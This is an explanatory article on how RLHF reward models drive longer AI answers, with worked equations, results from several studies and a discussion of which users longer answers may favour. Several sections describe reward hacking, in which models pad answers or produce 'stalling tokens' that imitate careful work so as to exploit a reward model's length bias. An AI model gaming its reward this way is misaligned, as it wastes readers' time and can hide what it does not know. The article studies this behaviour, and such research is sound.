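# How reward models shape the length and thoroughness of AI answers, and which users this favours

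## How ratings of helpfulness become longer answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on people's judgements of their answers. Raters compare answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict those picks, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI established the standard version of this method in 2022 with InstructGPT. Developers now combine RLHF with other kinds of training, but it still strongly affects the style of a model's answers, including their length.

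A language model fresh from its initial training on web text continues whatever text it receives instead of answering questions. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (RLHF), gives the example of the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush and then produces scraps of unrelated web pages. Developers therefore first train the model on examples of questions with good answers, a step known as instruction tuning. They then train it on preferences, which changes its answers again. Lambert shows how two models from the Tülu 3 family answered the question of what RLHF is. The version with only instruction tuning wrote four paragraphs. The version with added preference training conveyed similar information but used headings, numbered lists and thirteen separate points, even though its developers had used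 a variant of the training designed to control length.

### From comparisons to a reward model

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers rely on comparisons because people can recognise a good answer more easily than they can write rules for one. According to Lambert, professional workforces supply much of the preference data for the best-known models. Companies also collect judgements from users, by showing them two answers side by side or putting thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a single answer. Some interfaces let raters record how strongly they prefer an answer. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, but reduced the ratings to wins or losses before fitting the reward model.

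Recording only which of two answers a rater prefers loses a lot of information. The preferred answer may be wrong if the other is worse. The record also usually leaves out the rater's reasons. If a rater picks the longer answer, researchers can't tell from the data whether it contained something useful, looked more diligent, or was correct and happened to be long.

The usual way of turning such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

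$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, while an answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance of being preferred and one that leads by two has an 88% chance. Developers usually build the reward model by altering a language model to output one number instead of text. They then adjust it to make the observed choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of $-\log P$ over all the recorded pairs. The formula uses only differences in score. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that comparisons therefore fix the scores for each prompt only up to an arbitrary constant. A score has meaning only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

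Length affects the scores through the same formula. Suppose one answer is 100 tokens longer than another (a token is a word or part of a word), the two are otherwise equally good, and raters choose the longer one 55% of the time. The formula gives this rate when the longer answer scores $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.2 points, higher, which is 0.002 points per extra token. A 55% preference is close to even, and a rater might not notice having it.

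The slope can also be negative. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports length-related biases in every reward model it covers, but their direction varies. An older model favoured wordy answers. Several newer ones, trained on data their developers had selected to remove that bias, penalised wordy answers and sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above a correct one. The drift described below assumes a positive slope; under a negative one, the same mathematics makes answers shorter.

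### From a small slope to a large change

In the last stage the language model, now called the policy, writes answers to a stock of prompts, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Left unchecked, this process would carry the policy towards strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a cost for moving away from the starting model. They measure the distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers, where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting model. The training objective is

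$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. (Some authors, including Halpern and colleagues, use the same letter for its reciprocal.) The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. For a given prompt, substituting $\pi^*$ into the objective turns it into $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The last term does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are equal, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. The ideal result of training is therefore the starting model with each answer's probability multiplied by an exponential of its score.

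Take a prompt to which the starting model gives answers of varying length, normally distributed with a mean of 200 tokens and a standard deviation of 50. Let the reward add 0.002 per token, as above, let everything else that affects the score be independent of length, and let $\beta$ be 0.05, close to the 0.04 that Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, used in experiments where answers did lengthen. The optimum multiplies the probability of each length $L$ by $\exp(0.002L/0.05)$, which is $\exp(0.04L)$. Multiplying a bell curve by an exponential slides it sideways without changing its width, as the exponents show:

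$$-\frac{(L-200)^2}{2 \times 50^2} + 0.04L = -\frac{(L-300)^2}{2 \times 50^2} + \text{constant}$$

The new mean is 300 tokens. In general,

$$\text{shift in mean length} = \frac{\text{slope} \times \text{variance}}{\beta} = \frac{0.002 \times 2500}{0.05} = 100 \text{ tokens}$$

Under the starting model about one answer in 44 ran past 300 tokens. Under the optimal policy half of them do.

A preference of 55 to 45 has thus made answers 50% longer. This happens because dividing a score gap by a $\beta$ of 0.05 multiplies it by 20, which raises the raters' odds to the twentieth power. Their odds of about 1.2 to 1 in favour of the longer answer become a factor of about 55. With $\beta$ at 1, the same slope would have moved the mean by five tokens. Halpern and colleagues make the general point that when the penalty is weak, errors that look minor in the reward model can grow large in the policy.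 The penalty does eventually stop the drift. The extra 100 tokens add 0.2 points of reward and 0.1 of penalty, but beyond a mean of 300, each further token adds more penalty than reward.

The formula also implies that drift grows with the variance in length of the starting model's answers, so length should shift more on a prompt that draws answers of widely varying length than on one that nearly always draws a single sentence. Halving the standard deviation from 50 tokens to 25 cuts the shift from 100 tokens to 25. The shift depends on the size of the reward model's scores as well as their order. Lamparth and colleagues note that doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so two reward models that rank every pair of answers identically can still produce policies whose answers differ in length. A reward model's accuracy at picking the right answer is therefore not enough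 to predict how far answers will lengthen.

This calculation simplifies real training. Scores may not rise linearly with length, developers usually cap answer length, and no algorithm reaches the exact optimum. The calculation shows in which direction training pushes answer length and roughly how strongly, but it doesn't predict how any particular chatbot will behave.

### Other routes to the same pressure

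Several common methods change parts of this pipeline but still depend on preferences. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and adjusts the policy directly on the recorded pairs, but its developers derived it from the same objective, so the policy's own probabilities serve as the score. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to each prompt and grades each one by its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Best-of-N samples N answers from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest score. In the worked example, the best of eight answers would average about 271 tokens if length alone decided the score. LLM judges are language models that stand in for raters, and Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a reward built on their verdicts inherits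 the judges' biases.

If the sampled answers are equally good and the reward model scores them differently only because of their length, GRPO's division by the standard deviation enlarges the small gaps in reward to the same scale as gaps caused by real differences in quality.

Reasoning models also write longer working before they answer, but for a different reason. Developers often train these models by rewarding correct final results in mathematics or code, which a program can check without a reward model. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, attribute the longer working to models taking many extra steps for a slightly better chance of being right. They attribute the growth of ordinary answers under RLHF to reward models' bias towards wordiness.

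### Length, verbosity and thoroughness

Length is the number of words or tokens in an answer. Verbosity is length that adds nothing, and thoroughness is how much of the relevant content the answer covers. Three answers to the question "How long should I boil an egg?" show how these differ.

| Answer | Words | Separate facts |
|---|---|---|
| About ten minutes for a firm yolk. | 7 | 1 |
| Great question! Boiling an egg is simple once you know the timing. For a firm yolk, boil it for about ten minutes. So ten minutes is the time to aim for. I hope that helps! | 35 | 1 |
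| About ten minutes for a firm yolk, or six for a runny one. Start timing when the egg goes into boiling water, and move it to cold water afterwards, or it will keep on cooking. | 35 | 4 |

The two longer answers are exactly the same length, so they would get the same score if only length counted. The padded one gives the cook no more information than the seven-word answer. Someone who has never boiled an egg may need all four facts in the thorough one, but someone with a pan already on the stove may want only the number.

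*Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (Poddar, Koley and colleagues, 2025) similarly divides the text of real answers into the minimal answer, additional helpful information, explanation, conversational touches, redundant text and irrelevant text. Two of the researchers labelled 500 answers from ten language models to mainly factual questions. On average, the minimal answer made up about 42% of the text, additional helpful information about 21% and irrelevant text about 18%. These shares do not describe current chatbots, because the models were small or mid-sized ones from 2023 and 2024, and some gave very rambling answers. Even so, the categories show that cutting an answer down to its minimum removes explanations along with the padding.

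Graders can also judge length separately from content. The instructions in *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) tell the grader that a short answer with little in it is "empty, not concise", and that a long answer full of useful content is not verbose. Coverage is scored separately. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes an earlier method that splits a model's win rate into a part that does not depend on length and a part that reflects the amount of information in the answer. Strictly, length bias is only the preference for longer answers that remains after accounting for content. A simple correlation between length and score mixes that bias with a reasonable preference for fuller answers.

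### How longer answers could favour some users

A policy trained on this objective could serve some groups of users better than others, even though the objective has no term for user groups. This could happen in three ways, which call for different evidence and remedies.

Everyone might get answers of the same length, and that length might suit some people better than others. In the worked example, the policy settles at about 300 tokens for a given prompt, whoever types it. A person who wanted 300 tokens benefits from the training, while a person who was content with 200 now has 50% more to read. Any harm comes from differences in readers' taste, time, reading ability or screen size. Comparing the answers would not reveal it, so researchers would have to ask readers or watch what they do.

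The model might also give different answers to different people. Its output depends on the prompt, and people's prompts differ in language, dialect, spelling and amount of context, and sometimes include a statement of who is asking. Both the reward model's slope and the variance of the starting model's answers can vary with these differences. If one group's phrasing draws answers with a standard deviation of 50 tokens and another's draws answers with a standard deviation of 25, the same slope lengthens the first group's answers by 100 tokens and the second's by 25. Researchers can look for this without any readers by sending the same question in different wordings and comparing the answers.

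Alternatively, the raters may differ from the users. A reward model has to generalise from the people who supplied its data to everyone who will use the product. Halpern and colleagues list this step alongside the more familiar ones of generalising from known prompts and answers to new ones. Lambert treats it as an open question whether preferences that people express at work, under an employer's instructions, carry over to the public. Raters and users could plausibly differ on length, because a rater often judges quickly and a long answer can look more complete at a glance, whereas a user has to read the answer and act on it. If so, the slope of 0.002 is accurate for raters but not for users. Testing this requires judgements from both groups on the same answers.

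These mechanisms can operate together, and a bias in favour of length is not enough to show that any of them is at work. Evidence that answers have grown longer is about the policy, so claiming that this favours a particular group also requires evidence linking the change to that group's answers, reading or preferences.

Researchers also disagree about how to interpret raters' preference for longer answers. Some see it as a flaw that training exploits. The reward model learns to reward length because it tends to accompany good answers, and the policy then produces length instead of quality. Wang and colleagues class this as the most common form of reward hacking. Others think people do want fuller answers, and that longer ones win comparisons because they tend to contain more of what the reader needs. A third view is that the problem lies in averaging, because a single score fitted to many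 raters pulls every answer towards one typical length even though readers want different lengths.

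## The view that longer answers exploit a flaw in the reward model

Two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, its researchers noticed that training on human preferences made a model write more. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts. To limit the effect of length on quality, they used only posts whose writers had included a summary of 24 to 48 tokens. The trained models still learned to write longer summaries than the posts' writers had, and raters preferred them.

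To see how much of this preference came from length, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the raters' choices. Its inputs were which model or person wrote each summary and the logarithm of the ratio of the two lengths. With that logarithm set to zero, the regression predicts what raters would choose if both summaries were equally long. This correction lowered the preference for the trained models over the human writers by about five percentage points, but the largest model still won about 65% of the time. Length explained roughly a third of that model's lead over one trained only to imitate human summaries.

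Stiennon and colleagues also tested their reward models on summaries that people had edited to improve them. Other people compared each edited summary with the original, without knowing which was which. When the edited version was longer, these raters preferred it 88.6% of the time, and the largest reward model scored it higher 89.2% of the time. When the edited version was shorter, the raters preferred it 76.2% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 66.0% of the time. The reward model therefore undervalued edits that improved a summary by shortening it.

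Two projects from 2021 show how much raters' instructions matter. For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, raters had to imagine that each summary had a word budget equal to its own length, and to say which summary used its budget better. Under that rule, length had no significant effect on the ratings. In *WebGPT*, by Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, a model searched the web to answer questions from Reddit, and raters compared its answers using five criteria in rough order of importance. Additional helpful information came third and irrelevant information came last, except in extreme cases. A rater who followed this list would often be right to choose the longer answer.

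### Longer answers and higher scores in three datasets

Singhal and colleagues later used the WebGPT comparisons as one of three datasets in a detailed study of the problem. Earlier researchers had largely dismissed growing length as a side effect of the training algorithm, but Singhal and colleagues asked whether it was the main thing training achieved. Using language models with seven billion parameters, they trained a reward model on each dataset and then a policy against each reward model.

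The preferences in WebGPT came from paid raters, and those in the second dataset, Stack, came from upvotes on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The third, RLCD, used no human judgements of the answers. A language model wrote pairs of replies under contrasting instructions, such as a request for unhelpful output, and one reply in each pair was labelled as preferred. The average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230 on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack, and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

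Scores from the reward models rose too. To find out how much of the rise came from length, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into groups 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after training within each group. They called the average of these differences the non-length reward gain:

$$\text{non-length reward gain} = \frac{\sum_b n_b\,\big(\bar r_b^{\,\text{after}} - \bar r_b^{\,\text{before}}\big)}{\sum_b n_b}$$

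Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, counting both models, and $\bar r_b$ is their average score before or after training. Suppose short answers score 0 and long ones 0.8, and training raises both by 0.05. If the starting model writes 90% short answers and the trained model writes 90% long ones, the average score rises from 0.08 to 0.77, a gain of 0.69. Only 0.05 of this, or 7%, comes from better answers of a given length, and the rest comes from writing long answers more often.

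On WebGPT, the average score rose by 0.82, of which 0.02, or about 2%, was not explained by longer answers. The share not explained by length was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that only counts tokens. An answer of length $\ell$ received the reward

$$1 - \left|\frac{\ell}{L} - 1\right|$$

where $L$ is a target length: 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. An answer exactly on target scores 1, and an answer half as long scores 0.5. They kept the KL penalty. For comparison, they also sampled eight answers from the untrained policy and kept the longest. An LLM judge then compared each method's answers with those of the starting model on 500 prompts per dataset.

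| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward: average tokens | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Learned reward: win rate | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Length-only reward: average tokens | 118 | 252 | 98 |
| Length-only reward: win rate | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of eight: average tokens | 141 | 249 | 117 |
| Longest of eight: win rate | 48% | 57% | 52% |

With 500 prompts, chance alone moves a win rate by about two points, so the reward model trained on thousands of comparisons showed no visible advantage over a reward that only counted tokens. This is the best single piece of evidence for the view that RLHF, at least in this form, mostly made answers longer.

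The last two rows complicate that reading. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight answers was longer than the length-trained policy's answers, yet its win rate with the judge was much lower. Length training must therefore have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty is responsible, because repetitive text would move the policy far from the starting model. The policy may therefore have had to lengthen its answers by making them more descriptive. When they removed the penalty, answers on these two datasets grew to more than 160 tokens, but win rates fell to 53% and 51%.

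### Why reward models rely on length

The preference data only moderately favoured longer answers. The longer answer was preferred in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. But when reward models trained on these datasets scored eight answers to the same prompt, the within-prompt correlation between length and score averaged 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. A correlation of 0.72 means that length accounts for about half of the variation in scores. WebGPT favoured longer answers the least, yet its reward model's scores correlated most strongly with length.

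These figures are compatible because a correlation measures how closely scores follow length, not how steeply they rise with it. A reward model that had learned only the raters' slight preference for longer answers would have a correlation of 1 with length but agree with the raters just 55.7% of the time. The WebGPT reward model agreed with them 61.5% of the time, less than six points more. Its high correlation with length probably reflects how little else it had learned.

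To find the cause, Singhal and colleagues tracked individual pairs of answers through the reward model's training, recording the preferred answer's score minus the other's. This gap stayed near zero for most pairs, so the reward model was learning little from them. Where the gap became large, the longer answer usually had the higher score, both when it was the preferred answer and when the reward model was confidently wrong. A minority of easy pairs had apparently taught the reward model to favour length, and it did so even in pairs where the shorter answer was preferred.

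If so, removing the lean from the data should help, and the researchers tried this by discarding pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. The results differed sharply:

- On WebGPT, the correlation with length disappeared, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, hardly better than tossing a coin.
- On RLCD, the correlation stayed at 0.62 even though the data were balanced.
- On Stack, the correlation disappeared and accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%, which is still well above chance. A policy trained on this reward model wrote answers of 148 tokens, shorter than the starting model's 203, and the judge preferred them to those from standard training 57% of the time.

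Changes to the later reinforcement learning stage, such as a heavier KL penalty, shortened many of the answers but never brought them back to their original length. Both results suggest that the reward model is the main source of the problem. The result on Stack also shows that a reward model can learn a signal other than length when the data contain one that is easy enough to pick up.

Wang and colleagues build a general theory on findings like these. People want answers to be accurate, relevant, clear and concise, but a reward model reduces all of this to one number. That number best reflects the features that are easiest to detect, and length is among them. Adding words then becomes an easier way for the policy to raise its score than improving its reasoning. Wang and colleagues argue that the problem comes from optimising any imperfect proxy for what people want, and they note that DPO,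 which has no separate reward model, shows the same tendency.

If length is only a by-product of how reward models learn, the extra words help nobody, and they most burden people who read slowly or have little time. But this assumes that the extra words add nothing useful, and the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that answers got longer.

### Weaknesses in the evidence

Wang and colleagues write that Singhal's team showed models padding their text with repeated statements and empty phrases. But the team's main experiments measured token counts, reward scores and win rates, none of which separates padding from useful detail. The non-length reward gain doesn't separate them either. If training teaches a policy to include two more relevant facts, the answer moves into a group of longer answers, and the method attributes the improvement to length. A low non-length gain therefore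 shows that scores rose with length, but it can't show that the added text was worthless. The suggestion that the length-trained policy became more descriptive implies that some of that text may have been useful.

The 2% figure for WebGPT is also less reliable than it looks, because training lengthened the answers so much that few groups contained answers from both models to compare. Singhal and colleagues recognised this and repeated the analysis with a KL penalty three times as heavy, which produced answers averaging 120 tokens. The non-length share was then 15%, which is still small but probably the better estimate.

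Stack fits the theory least well, with over half of its gain unrelated to length under either penalty. The researchers offer two possible reasons, and the experiments don't show which is right. One is that the starting model's answers were already close to the maximum length allowed, which would make Stack a poor test of the theory. The other is that technical questions may depend more on qualities other than length. In that case, the effect would vary with the kind of question, and people who ask for technical help might see less of it than people who ask for general explanations.

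Another concern is the judge, which consisted of OpenAI models prompted to imitate 12 different human raters. Singhal and colleagues warn that it may favour length itself. If it did so strongly, picking the longest of eight answers should have won easily everywhere. It won clearly only on Stack, so a simple preference for length can't explain all the results. But no people read the trained models' answers, and a length-only reward might produce answers that satisfy a simulated judge but not a person. The results also come from small models and from reward models that were often inaccurate, with one right on only about three pairs in five. They may not apply to better reward models, which can use more than length to judge an answer.

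### Uncertainty as another cause of wordiness

Models might also write too much for a reason unrelated to reward. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, argue that language models become wordy when they are unsure, much as people hesitate. The researchers gave 14 models questions with correct answers of at most three words, told them to reply as concisely as possible, and counted any reply of more than three tokens as verbose. Llama 3 70B, the most concise model, gave verbose replies 14% of the time on average, and GPT-4o did so 29%.

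Many of these replies avoided the question. When asked for the size of a dataset, one model replied "It is very large" instead of giving the correct answer, 3029. Other replies repeated the question or listed several possible answers. Zhang and colleagues scored replies by recall, the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the reply. Adding words can't lower this score, yet verbose replies scored about 12 points lower than concise ones on average. In all four models they examined for uncertainty, longer replies were associated with greater uncertainty.

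They also propose that a model's uncertainty makes its replies longer. When a model is confident, one informative first word stands out from the alternatives, but when it is unsure, the probabilities are flatter and it often starts with a safe word that carries little information. A reply can't stop after such a word, so it grows longer.

The evidence that uncertainty makes replies longer is a correlation, and hard questions could independently make replies both longer and less accurate. A limit of three tokens is also of little use for judging explanations or advice, where a good answer may need several paragraphs. Zhang and colleagues did not compare models before and after preference training, so their results don't show whether training creates the behaviour, strengthens it or has no effect on it.

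Uncertainty explains why some of a model's answers are longer than others better than it explains why all of them grow during training. In the WebGPT experiment, the policy's answers more than doubled in length, and it is hard to see why the policy would have become so much less certain. Uncertainty and a flaw in the reward model could still reinforce each other. If a rater can't tell which of three listed answers is correct, the list may look safer than a single wrong answer, and training would then reward listing. Researchers could separate the two causes by comparing growth on easy and hard questions. Answers should grow mainly on questions that are hard for the model if uncertainty is the cause, but on easy questions too if the reward model is flawed.

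Padding wastes the reader's time on an easy question, but on a hard one it can hide that the model doesn't know the answer. Readers who take length for thoroughness are the most likely to be misled. Zhang and colleagues warn that differences in accuracy between long and short answers could disadvantage users depending on which length they prefer, but they did not test this on users.

### Newer models and reasoning

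The pattern has continued in more recent training, though often in a milder form. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) describes a clear case in models that write out their thinking before answering. Without a length penalty, the answers grew rapidly while the thinking stayed about as long as before. The researchers interpret this as reward hacking, since the extra text appeared in the answer and not in the reasoning. With a penalty, both parts grew together and the answers were shorter than without it.

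In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled comparison. They trained copies of the base model Qwen3-4B with the same algorithm, the same number of prompts and no KL penalty, changing only the type of prompt and the source of the reward. Some copies learned from a reward model and others from a program that checks final answers.

On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the untrained model's typical answer was 668 tokens long. This rose to 729 tokens after training on chat prompts with the reward model, while training with answer-checking programs cut it to between 434 and 440. But when Yin and colleagues used the same reward model with mathematics prompts, the typical AlpacaEval answer fell to 400 tokens. Answers to mathematics problems stayed close to their original length in every case.

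Most of the benefit of this training did not come from length. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, the model trained on chat with the reward model had a win rate 15.2 points higher than the one trained to get mathematics answers right. The lead was still 14.2 points after a statistical correction for length and formatting, although the judge was again a language model and such a correction removes only the effects that its formula can capture. The result still differs greatly from the WebGPT experiment, in which a policy constrained by a KL penalty more than doubled its answer length for almost no other gain. With a newer reward model and no penalty, this model's answers were 9% longer than the untrained model's and improved in ways that length doesn't explain.

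Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, found a similarly modest increase in length in two reasoning models. Training for quality alone raised the average output, including thinking, by about 10% in each, from 3,792 to 4,207 tokens in one and from 6,571 to 7,199 in the other. The researchers then added a bonus for shorter answers among those already scoring above average. This cut the output by about a third and kept nearly all of the gain in quality.

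That result supports the view that much of the text was unnecessary, but it also suggests that this round of training was not the main cause. The bonus removed more than three times as many tokens as the training had added, so most of the excess was there beforehand. The models may have learned it from earlier preference training, from examples, or from being rewarded for correct reasoning. Weng and colleagues counted thinking and answer tokens together, so it's unclear how much of the reduction a reader would notice.

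A flawed reward can make answers too short as well as too long. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) describes training a model to answer questions about sound. When the researchers rewarded only the outcome, the model's responses shrank almost to nothing. When they also scored its reasoning against a list of criteria but left out the length penalty, the responses grew until training became unstable, without a matching gain in accuracy.

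Length bias can also enter reasoning models through the scoring of individual steps. Wang and colleagues describe research in which reward models that grade each step gave longer steps higher scores even when the logic was the same. They also report that models may produce "stalling tokens", repetitive thoughts or pointless self-corrections that look like careful work. But some of the extra reasoning is useful. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compares models trained with several length-control methods and finds that accuracy in mathematics and coding rises with length up to a point, then levels off or falls.

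## The view that people want fuller answers

Raters may prefer longer answers simply because those answers contain more information. If so, a reward model is partly right to favour length, and would undervalue some good answers if it ignored length.

*HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) suggests that raters may favour long answers because these are likely to contain more relevant information. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) makes a similar case about LLM judges. It splits an answer's appeal into desirability and information mass, the amount of information the answer carries. Longer answers usually carry more information, so a judge that responds only to information will still tend to pick them.

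*One Bias After Another* finds this account more convincing than the idea that length is merely a misleading cue, so its test doesn't require reward models to ignore length everywhere. The researchers took correct answers to mathematics questions, averaging about 170 words, and had a language model expand them to nearly 480. Since both versions are correct, an unbiased reward model should score them equally. This works in mathematics because a solution can get longer without becoming more correct. Medical or legal advice is harder to test this way because expanding it usually adds content.

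### When the right length depends on the question

In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier attempts to remove length bias went wrong by treating every question alike. They say a request to "explain to me like I'm five" calls for a long and detailed answer, while a question about what gives garlic its spice calls for a direct one. The first example is debatable, since a simple explanation could also be short. If they are right, a reward model that suppresses length everywhere will misjudge answers to questions that call for detail.

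Their alternative is a reward model that learns how much length should count for each prompt. A language model reads the prompt and answer, and two small output layers each produce a score from what it has read. One score, $q$, is meant to capture quality and the other, $\ell$, the appeal of length. A third output layer analyses the prompt and sets a weight, $w$. The final score is

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + w(x)\,\ell(x,y)$$

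Suppose the longer of two answers leads by 1 point on the length score and trails by 0.3 on quality. The longer answer wins by 0.2 points if length has a weight of 0.5 for that prompt, but loses by 0.2 if the weight is 0.1.

Training has to keep the two scores from measuring the same thing. Bu and colleagues first train each score to predict raters' choices, using the Bradley-Terry formula. They then add a term that penalises any correlation between the quality score and token count, and rewards a correlation between the length score and token count. Another term pushes the two output layers to draw on different features of the text. Finally, they also train the combined score to predict raters' choices, so the model learns the weights without anyone labelling prompts as needing long or short answers.

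The researchers tested the method on the WebGPT comparisons with a seven-billion-parameter model. They compared it with a standard reward model, with the balanced data that Singhal and colleagues had tried, and with ODIN, a method that also learns a separate length score but discards it. They then trained a policy on each reward model and had GPT-4o compare each policy's answers with those of the policy trained on the standard reward model.

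| | Standard | Balanced data | ODIN | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with raters | 62.2% | 59.1% | 57.9% | 63.2% |
| Errors where raters chose the shorter answer | 64.2% | 37.2% | 39.1% | 46.6% |
| Errors where raters chose the longer answer | 19.5% | 44.3% | 45.1% | 30.5% |
| Change in answer length after training | +32% | −37% | +4% | +15% |
| Wins and losses against standard | – | 25% / 45% | 28% / 31% | 37% / 28% |

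The adaptive reward model agreed with raters slightly more often than the standard one, and answers from the policy trained on it grew about half as much. Those answers also won more comparisons than they lost. A bias towards length in the judge can't explain those wins, because the winning policy wrote shorter answers on average.

The two rows of errors show how far each reward model leans towards longer answers, but not whether it can identify the questions that need them. Bu and colleagues call a pair "length-sensitive" if the longer answer won and "length-neutral" if it didn't, whatever the question was. A reward model that always picked the longer answer would therefore get every length-sensitive pair right and every length-neutral pair wrong.

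In another, more direct test, the researchers used posts from Reddit forums on academia, cooking, baking and legal advice. They lengthened the answers people had preferred and shortened the rejected ones, then did the reverse. The difference in a reward model's accuracy between the two versions shows how heavily it relies on length. The adaptive model relied more on length in forums where people's own ratings tracked length more closely, and it matched these differences better than the standard model or ODIN did. This is the best evidence in the paper that the value of length varies with the subject, although it covers only four forums.

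The gain in accuracy mostly disappeared in four further tests, on two other datasets and two other base models. The adaptive method always beat balanced data and ODIN, but the standard reward model was more accurate in three of the four. On technical questions from Stack Exchange, for example, the standard model matched people's preferences 60.7% of the time and the adaptive one 59.1%. The adaptive method is a better way of reducing length bias than the other two, but it does not reliably predict preferences better than the standard model, which leaves the bias in.

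Some researchers who try to remove length bias altogether accept that people can prefer fuller answers. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) train a reward model so that its scores are as unrelated to length as possible. They acknowledge as a limitation that the true correlation between length and human preference may not be zero, because people often rate a thorough explanation with supporting evidence above a brief, vague one, and some prompts explicitly ask for a long answer. If they are right, removing all correlation between reward and length is an overcorrection.

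### Rating verbosity separately from helpfulness

The HelpSteer datasets, which NVIDIA released for training reward models, contain several ratings of each answer rather than a single preference. For the first dataset, about 200 raters in the United States scored some 37,000 answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They scored each answer on its own, without comparing it to another.

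*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) repeated the exercise with about 1,000 raters, newer models and at least three raters per answer. The table gives the correlation of each rating with helpfulness.

| | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Length in characters | 0.20 | 0.08 |

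Verbosity on its own accounts for about 7% of the variation in helpfulness in the first dataset, and less than 0.5% in the second. This is evidence against the claim that people simply like long answers. *HelpSteer2* interprets the drop as a sign that verbosity influenced the newer raters less, and presents this as an advantage, because a reward model trained on such data can learn that verbosity adds little to helpfulness.

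The drop may have other causes. Answers in the second dataset averaged 1,493 characters, against 497 in the first, so extra detail may have helped when answers were terse and stopped helping once they were full. The prompts also differed, with most of the second set coming from conversations with ChatGPT that people had shared, while the first set leaned towards business tasks such as summarising a document. The correlations also pool answers to many prompts. If people want more detail on some questions and less on others, as Bu and colleagues argue, the two preferences could cancel out and leave a correlation near zero.

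It is also unclear what the verbosity rating measures. *HelpSteer* describes verbosity in its introduction as the amount of detail in an answer, but its instructions told raters that an answer low in verbosity is direct and has no extra wording. The rating could therefore reflect thoroughness, padding or both. The instructions also placed repetition under coherence and coverage under correctness, which required an answer to include everything the prompt asked for. Much of what makes an answer full therefore counted towards correctness, the rating most closely tied to helpfulness. The weak result for verbosity is compatible with a strong wish for complete answers, but the correctness rating combines completeness with factual accuracy and can't show how much each contributed.

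The researchers also used the first dataset to train a model that takes the desired ratings as an instruction. Raising the verbosity setting lengthened its average answer from 422 characters to 1,125. When the researchers left the verbosity ratings out of training, the model's score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions graded by GPT-4, fell from 7.54 to 7.07. Keeping verbosity as a separate rating seems to have helped the model, even though verbosity by itself is a weak indicator of helpfulness.

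Training on these preferences still made answers longer. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), raters compared pairs of answers, following guidelines to mark down both incompleteness and unnecessary verbosity. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons, then used it to train a policy with 70 billion parameters. With REINFORCE, the reinforcement learning algorithm that raised the reward most, the average answer grew 27%, from 1,729 characters to 2,200. The policy's win rate on AlpacaEval, statistically corrected for length, rose from 38.1% to 57.6%, which the researchers take as a sign that the extra text is meaningful.

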